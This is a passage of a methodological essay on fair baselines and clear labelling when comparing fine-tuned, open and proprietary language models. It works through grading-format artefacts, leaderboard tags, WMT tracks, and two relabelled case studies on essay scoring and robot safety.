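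The first and third of these problems have partial remedies. Researchers can fine-tune the open model using LoRA with default settings too, and can add a version that starts from the developer's chat release. If the proprietary model still leads, the comparison rules out the explanation that only the open model had seen the task data, but not an advantage from the provider's training method.

### Baselines that score below their true level

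A controlled baseline is useful only if the researchers test it properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this point in a 2025 essay on seven popular reinforcement learning papers. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below what its developer or an independent group had measured. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. The likely causes of the low starting scores were wrong answer formats, grading programs that missed correct answers, poor temperature settings, short output limits and prompts without worked examples.

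One of the papers reported that training with random rewards added 21.4 points on MATH500 to a base score of about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.3%, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points. That figure may be too low, because better settings might have raised the trained model's score as well. Both models need retesting under the same conditions, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release checkpoints and individual answers.

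Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran this kind of check on released models. Programs that mark mathematics answers often look for the final answer inside a box made with mathematical markup. Training that rewards correct answers teaches a model to use the box. A base model that writes "The correct answer is B" may get no credit, while the trained model passes by putting the same B in a box.

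Lyu saved the outputs of base and trained models and marked them twice, once with programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. The part of the gain due to format is

$$D = g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $g_{\text{reported}}$ is the gain according to the public program and $g_{\text{fixed}}$ is the gain when the same rules find answers in both models' text. On 500 science questions, one model appeared to gain 30.6 points. The second program found only 9.8, so 20.8 points came from the format.

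Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The figure was 77% when other language models read the answers in place of Lyu's program. Format still accounted for 79% of the gain when the prompt included an instruction to box the answer.

The result doesn't apply to every model or test. In a 32B pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. On free-form mathematics, both the base and trained 7B models already put their answers in the box, so format added close to nothing to the gain when the marking program read only the box. Lyu also chose the prompts and used some marking programs on tests that their makers don't use them for, so subtracting 82% from published gains isn't justified. But anyone with saved outputs can repeat the check on an ordinary processor, without new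 training.

Settings that suit one model can also handicap another. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and that changing the hardware moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend choosing the best sampling settings for each model and averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

Researchers disagree about how to prompt the starting model. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model prompted with worked examples, because the examples are so easy to add. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) instead gave both models the same prompt without examples, so that examples wouldn't affect how the base model reasons. Using the same prompt shows how training changed the model's response to that prompt. A paper that claims a new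 ability also needs to compare the models using the best prompt for each, which shows whether training achieved something that prompting couldn't. Reporting both comparisons takes little extra work.

Baselines can be weak even when researchers act in good faith. As *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, the people testing a new method usually choose its competitors, run them and decide which benchmarks to report. They also have more reason to look for a mistake when their own model scores badly than when a competitor does. The same paper cites a review of 76 studies that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than numerical methods. Sixty of those studies under-reported the performance of the numerical methods.

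### Improving one score on a balanced model

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting checkpoint can mislead even when the checkpoint's score is accurate. Developers tune a finished chat model to do reasonably well at many things, including conversation, mathematics, safety and following instructions. Further training on chat data may raise its chat score by weakening some of its other abilities.

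Matrenok and colleagues warn in a footnote that training a finished chat model, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, on a narrow chat dataset can raise its AlpacaEval score, but the gain doesn't show where the model has got worse. They therefore started from models that, as far as they knew, had been through SFT but not preference optimisation.

Starting earlier in training makes it easier to see what a new preference method adds, but it doesn't reveal what the method makes worse. The main results for Matrenok and colleagues' chat models are AlpacaEval win rates and reward-model scores, which both measure chat quality. Showing that a gain came without losses also requires tests of other abilities. Instruction following may be a good one to test first, because DPO raised Olmo 3's chat scores but slightly lowered some of its instruction-following scores.

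Researchers who start from a finished chat model should rerun the benchmarks its developer reported and give the results from before and after fine-tuning. A specialised tool may not need every ability, so a loss elsewhere can be acceptable. But a model that gains 8 points on chat and loses 6 on mathematics should be labelled a specialised version of its starting model, not an improved general model.

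### A minimum set for a small budget

Few laboratories have the resources to run all seven baselines. Which ones they need depends on whether their claim is about cause, choice, existence or a gap.

| Claim | Minimum set | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Our training improved this model | The starting checkpoint, with a prompt and marking rules that suit it | None |
| Our data are better than ordinary SFT data | The starting checkpoint and the generic SFT version | One run per seed |
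| Our data still help after preference optimisation | Generic and own-data versions, both with the preference stage | One more SFT run and two preference runs per seed |
| Users should choose our model | The developer's chat release and the best product the users could buy, both with developed prompts | None, unless users would fine-tune the product |
| Some system can do this task | Any one model that does it | None |
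| Open models trail proprietary ones | The strongest model of each kind, with equal effort on prompts | None |

A lab that can do only one extra training run should usually train the generic SFT baseline, because without it the lab can't tell whether its own data matter. The next priority is to train both versions with a second seed, especially if the effect is only a few points.

Testing a second base model from another family is often more informative than adding another benchmark. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) warns that many surprising conclusions about reinforcement learning rest on Qwen models trained on mathematics, and finds that several of the effects appear mainly on tasks the model is already good at. Model size can matter too. One of the datasets that Nezhurina and colleagues compared ranked near the bottom for their smallest model, with 0.13 billion parameters, but rose to the middle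 at 1.7 billion. A result from a small model may therefore not hold for the larger one that people want to use.

Some of the most useful checks need no training. Researchers can score saved answers with a second program, run the starting checkpoint with its recommended settings, and give it a few worked examples in the prompt. If its score rises by 10 points, they can correct the baseline before a reviewer finds the problem. A laboratory that can't afford the generic baseline can still publish the gain over a well-tested starting checkpoint, as long as it credits that gain to the training as a whole and not to its own data in particular.

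## Labelling the comparison in tables and text

Careful baselines can still mislead if a paper puts every score in one column and bolds the highest. If nothing separates the rows of the invented table, many readers will compare the 58% with the 76% and look for a single cause of the gap.

### What to put in each row

Readers need five facts about each model:

- Whether its row is a controlled baseline or a reference row.
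- Which training stages it went through, which it skipped and which its developer hasn't disclosed.
- Whether the researchers fine-tuned it for the task, put worked examples in its prompt or gave it only an instruction.
- Its version, the date of the test and any setting that could noticeably change the score, such as reasoning effort or tools.
- Any link between the model, the training data and the judge, because such links can cause preference leakage.

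The full log of the test can go in an appendix, but these facts need to be close to the score.

"Undisclosed" is a better entry than a guess, and it does not mean the same as "none". If a technical report lists SFT and reinforcement learning but no preference stage, the right entry is "none reported", because the developer may have left a stage out. When a commercial chat model generated the training answers, "SFT on answers from GPT-4.1" is better than "SFT only", because it shows where the fine-tuned model could have inherited the effects of preference optimisation.

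Here is the invented table with these facts and an open-weight chat model added. All models answered the same 500 questions, and a program rather than an LLM judge checked the answers.

| Model | Training stages | Preparation for this test | Version and settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlled comparison* | | | | |
| Starting checkpoint | Pretraining | Prompt only | Downloaded 2 November 2026 | 41% |
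| Same, with generic SFT | Pretraining, SFT | 8,000 everyday requests | Same | 50% |
| Same, with the researchers' SFT | Pretraining, SFT | 8,000 examples of the task | Same | **58%** |
| *For reference* | | | | |
| Open-weight chat model | Pretraining, SFT, DPO | Prompt only; earlier practice unknown | Downloaded 2 November 2026 | 68% |
| Proprietary chat model | Undisclosed | Prompt only; earlier practice undisclosed | API, 9 November 2026, high effort, no tools requested | **76%** |

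A footnote for this table could read:

> Models listed "for reference" differ from the others in pretraining, post-training, preparation for this test and serving system, so they are not controlled baselines. Some of these differences are undisclosed. The proprietary score is from 9 November 2026 at high reasoning effort, and later versions of the service may score differently.

Bold type marks the best score within each group, so that readers don't rank the 58% against the 76%. If the data can't separate the top two scores in a group, marking both or neither is better. If an LLM judge scored the answers, the footnote should name it and mention whether its maker also made other models involved in the comparison, for example "The judge and the model that wrote the SFT answers come from the same company as the proprietary model."

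### Wordings that overclaim

The text around a table can undo its labels. In these examples, GPT-X stands for any proprietary model.

| Overclaim | Problem | Wording the results support |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model matches GPT-X" | The data may also fit a clear lead for GPT-X | "Our model scored 66% and GPT-X 70% (95% interval for the difference: −1 to 9 points)" |
| "SFT alone beats RLHF" | The models differ in much more than RLHF | "Our SFT model scored higher than GPT-X, whose post-training is undisclosed" |
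| "A 7B model outperforms GPT-X" | Only one model had training for the task | "After training on 8,000 examples of the task, our 7B model scored higher than GPT-X did with a prompt alone" |
| "Our data closes half the gap to GPT-X" | The other half may have quite different causes | "Our training raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. GPT-X scored 76%" |

Saying that one model "matches" another takes more evidence than a difference that isn't statistically significant. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a match, say 3 points either way, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside that range. If two models disagree on 28% of the questions, like the last two in the two-by-two example, showing a match within 3 points takes about 1,200 questions even when their scores are identical.

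Reporting one model's score as a percentage of another's is also unreliable. If the fine-tuned model scores 58% and GPT-X scores 76%, the fine-tuned model "reaches 76% of GPT-X's performance". But if the test is multiple choice with four options, guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuned model is then 33 points above guessing and GPT-X is 51 points above, so the figure falls to 65%.

### Checklists for papers

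Michaelov and colleagues offer a checklist of three questions for papers that use models trained by other people.

The first question is whether any main claim depends on such a model behaving the same way beyond the test. Researchers who report only that a service scored 76% on a certain date can answer no and skip the other two questions. Those who write that their model matches GPT-X must answer yes, because readers will expect the result to hold next month.

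The second question is whether each system is clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to check. An open model needs at least a link and a download date. For a proprietary service, the answer is usually no, and the authors then have to justify using it in the paper. One good justification is that the study is about how people use a popular product.

The last question is whether enough is known about the model to support the claim, which depends on the aim. Text output can be enough to find out which model scores highest on a dataset. Crediting a score to a training method requires knowing enough about the model's design, including its training data, to rule out confounds. According to the guidance, it is also generally inappropriate to compare a product that can search the internet with a language model on its own.

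The checklist is useful for exposing claims that depend on a service staying the same. But authors fill it in once for the whole paper, so readers can't tell which rows of a table the answers apply to. It also has no questions about how closely the authors' training data resembled the test, or whether the judge is related to one of the models.

The software engineering guidelines by Baltes and colleagues call for papers to report model versions, settings, customisations, prompts and the tools around the model. In medicine, the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline covers a paper from title to discussion, with different items for different study designs and tasks. Both should improve methods sections, but a table can still show a score without any of that information beside it.

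### Tags on a leaderboard

Until it closed, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard tagged every row by model type. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, the types were pretrained, continuously pretrained, fine-tuned, chat and merged, and the tags were meant to make comparisons fair. Each row also recorded the exact version of the weights, their numerical precision and the base model, which helps anyone who wants to repeat a test. The leaderboard excluded closed models because their services can change and Hugging Face couldn't run them on its own computers.

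The full chat tag read "chat models (RLHF, DPO, IFT, ...)", where IFT means instruction fine-tuning, a kind of SFT. The tag covered models both with and without preference optimisation, so users could not compare SFT with RLHF by filtering on the tags.

The accuracy of the tags also depended on the developers' descriptions. clefourrier, in *[Help needed] Re-labelling models to separate different kinds of fine-tuning*, asked for volunteers to sort the fine-tuned models. The volunteer who sorted them counted a model as instruction-tuned if its description mentioned following instructions, and otherwise as simply fine-tuned. In *Update model types*, the maintainer of another leaderboard wrote that some descriptions had too little information to tell fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and continued pretraining apart.

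A model correctly tagged "pretrained" could still have been prepared for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose 56 base models with this tag and checked that no technical report mentioned fine-tuning. The newer models outscored the older ones, but their lead disappeared once all the models had the same task training.

Some tables have no way to record missing information. Hugging Face's *greek contents*, a results table for tests in Greek, uses the same columns as the old leaderboard but includes GPT-4. It lists GPT-4's precision as "bfloat16", although OpenAI hasn't disclosed the precision. The European Open Source AI Index handles this better by entering "unspecified", "unknown" or "Undisclosed" where it can't name a model's base, although one word with a fixed meaning would be clearer than three.

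### Tracks in shared tasks

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly task in which teams translate the same documents. WMT (2025) reduced its categories to two tracks. A constrained system must have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and its team must release the weights. All other systems are unconstrained, so GPT-4.1 shares a track with large open models. The constrained track ranks small open models only against each other. WMT (2026) kept these rules and required teams to fill in a questionnaire about their model.

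The track shows a model's size and availability, but little about its training and nothing about how it produces translations. The rules let teams use larger models in intermediate steps, such as distillation, so a small constrained system may have learned from the outputs of a much bigger one. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an unconstrained entry that generates several translations of each passage and then has language models compare them in pairs and vote. A chat model that translates each passage once would also be labelled unconstrained.

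*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) adds more detail. It uses grey for unconstrained systems, a triangle for systems the organisers ran themselves and a question mark for an unknown size. It also puts an "[M]" beside models that the organisers' standard prompt might have put at a disadvantage. This last mark is especially useful because readers see the warning next to the score it applies to.

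Kocmi and colleagues left two other problems unmarked. They mention only in the text that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics used in the ranking. Both LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, were also entrants. GPT-4.1 ranked its own output second for translation into both Czech and Egyptian Arabic, while Command A ranked GPT-4.1's output first for Czech and fourth for Egyptian Arabic. These rankings don't consistently suggest self-preference, but readers can check for it only if they know that the judges were also entrants.

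"Constrained" can have a stricter meaning, even at the same conference. In the model compression task of WMT (2026), every constrained team compresses the same model, Gemma 3 12B. The unconstrained track tests whether choosing a different model works better than compressing a common one (Gowda, 2026). The label identifies a controlled comparison in this task because differences between constrained entries can't come from the base model.

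MLPerf, a set of speed tests for machine-learning hardware and software, makes a similar distinction. Its closed division requires everyone to run an equivalent of the same reference model, while its open division allows other models. The labels show whether a faster result could come from an easier model. A table of chat models would need different labels, because most readers would take "closed" to mean that the weights are secret. Fixed rules also can't show how training differed between models that nobody can retrain.

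### Relabelling an essay-scoring study

In *When Rubrics Change*, Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to score school essays for critical thinking. They used 500 essays with human scores from 0 to 4 on six rubrics, such as how well the student deals with counterarguments. The models had to score essays on rubrics they hadn't been trained on.

The main measure is macro F1. For each of the five possible scores, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that score with the proportion of essays deserving that score that receive it. Macro F1 is the average of the five F1 values, so rare scores count as much as common ones.

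The abstract reports that the best fine-tuned model beat GPT-5-mini by 2.1 points and trailed GPT-5 by 1.9. With separate groups, the results look like this:

| Model | Preparation | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same starting model* | | | |
| Llama, label only | Prompt only | 0.222 | 37.2% |
| Llama, label only | Other essays and rubrics | 0.279 | 36.2% |
| Llama, justification and label | Other essays and rubrics, with justifications by GPT-4.1 | 0.353 | 39.9% |
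| Llama, justification and label | Same, plus the test essays with scores on other rubrics | **0.431** | **47.0%** |
| *For reference, training undisclosed* | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompt only | 0.410 | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt only | **0.450** | **53.2%** |

The same-model control is the strongest part of the study, but it isn't quite like-for-like. Ashok Kumar and colleagues credit fine-tuning with the rise from 0.222 to 0.353, but the prompted model gave only a label, while the fine-tuned model wrote a justification first. When both gave only a label, the gain was 5.7 points instead of 13.1, and accuracy fell slightly. Before fine-tuning, the model mostly used a few common scores, so some of the gain probably came from learning to use the whole scale.

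The claim about GPT-5-mini is much weaker. The Llama model was ahead on macro F1 but behind on accuracy, and it had already been trained on the test essays with human scores on other rubrics. When neither the essays nor the rubrics had appeared in training, the best version scored 0.403, just below GPT-5-mini. The significance tests compare each model with the fine-tuned baseline, not with GPT-5-mini. The test set has 600 scores, six for each of 100 essays. If all errors were independent, GPT-5-mini's lead of 2 points in accuracy would have a 95% interval of about −3 to 8.

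Both models have been through preference optimisation, since Meta used DPO to train Llama 3.1 Instruct, so the comparison can't be about SFT against RLHF. A fair label would describe Llama as "fine-tuned for this task, including on the test essays" and GPT-5-mini as "prompt only, other preparation undisclosed". Human scores were the standard, so no link to a judge model needs to be disclosed. The link to GPT-4.1 does need to be disclosed, because GPT-4.1 wrote the justifications used in training.

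### Relabelling a robot safety study

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The violation rate is the share of responses that GPT-5.4 classified as breaking at least one principle of medical ethics. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones.

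This study has reference comparisons and controlled ones too:

| Comparison | What differs | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Not controlled* | | |
| 26 proprietary and 46 open-weight models | Training, serving system, and possibly size and age | Medians of 23.7% and 72.8% |
| *Closer to controlled* | | |
| 14 medical models and their general counterparts | Mainly medical fine-tuning | 3.4 points lower on average for the medical models, not significant |
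| 17 models with and without a safety reminder | The prompt | Fell from 90.1% to 84.6% on average |

The gap between the medians is real for these models, but it doesn't measure the effect of keeping weights secret or of any training stage. The open models ranged from 0.6 to 685 billion parameters, and the larger and newer ones tended to be safer. Seventeen belonged to the Llama family, which averaged 80.7%, so a different selection could have produced a quite different median. Age doesn't explain the whole gap, since proprietary models also did better than open ones released around the same time. But the proprietary models ran through their makers' services, where hidden instructions or filters may have raised their scores.

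The medical pairs are better evidence about training. The violation rate fell in only seven of the fourteen pairs, so medical fine-tuning had no consistent effect. A label should also name the checkpoint each medical model started from, because a "general counterpart" could be a different release of the same base model.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the tested models, and other GPT models wrote and checked the instructions. Nakao and Takemoto acknowledge that they can't rule out shared biases. Claude models averaged 13.5% and GPT models 36.9%, so the judge didn't rank its own family first. A second judge from another company would still be a useful check on the exact rates.

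### When someone quotes the score alone

The most important qualification has to be in the same sentence as the number, because few people will probably read the rest of the labelling. A news story or a later paper will probably quote "beats GPT-5-mini" or "72.8%" without the footnote.

One way to do this is to make it part of the model's name. If every table, chart and sentence uses "GPT-5-mini (prompt only)", people who copy the name will often copy the condition too. The essay study's abstract goes some way towards this with "GPT-5-mini prompting", but it gives only the measure on which Llama won. A safer version would be:

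> Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on other rubrics raised macro F1 on unseen rubrics from 0.22 to 0.35. Adding the test essays, scored on other rubrics, to the training data raised it to 0.43. GPT-5-mini, with prompting only, had a macro F1 of 0.41 and slightly higher accuracy.

The robot study's abstract calls proprietary models "substantially safer than open-weight counterparts". "Counterparts" suggests matched pairs, which these models were not. The sentence could instead be:

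> The median violation rate was 23.7% for 26 proprietary services and 72.8% for 46 open-weight models, but the two groups were not matched for size, age or serving system.

If the paper's only claim is that a method improved a model, the authors can leave the proprietary score out of the abstract and keep it in the table. Readers choosing a product will have to look for that score in the table, but the headline number will be one the authors can explain from the study.

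Sometimes it is best not to publish a number that needs so many warnings. The WMT organisers stated repeatedly that their 2025 automatic ranking was preliminary and that human evaluation would replace it. In 2026, they didn't release a preliminary ranking.
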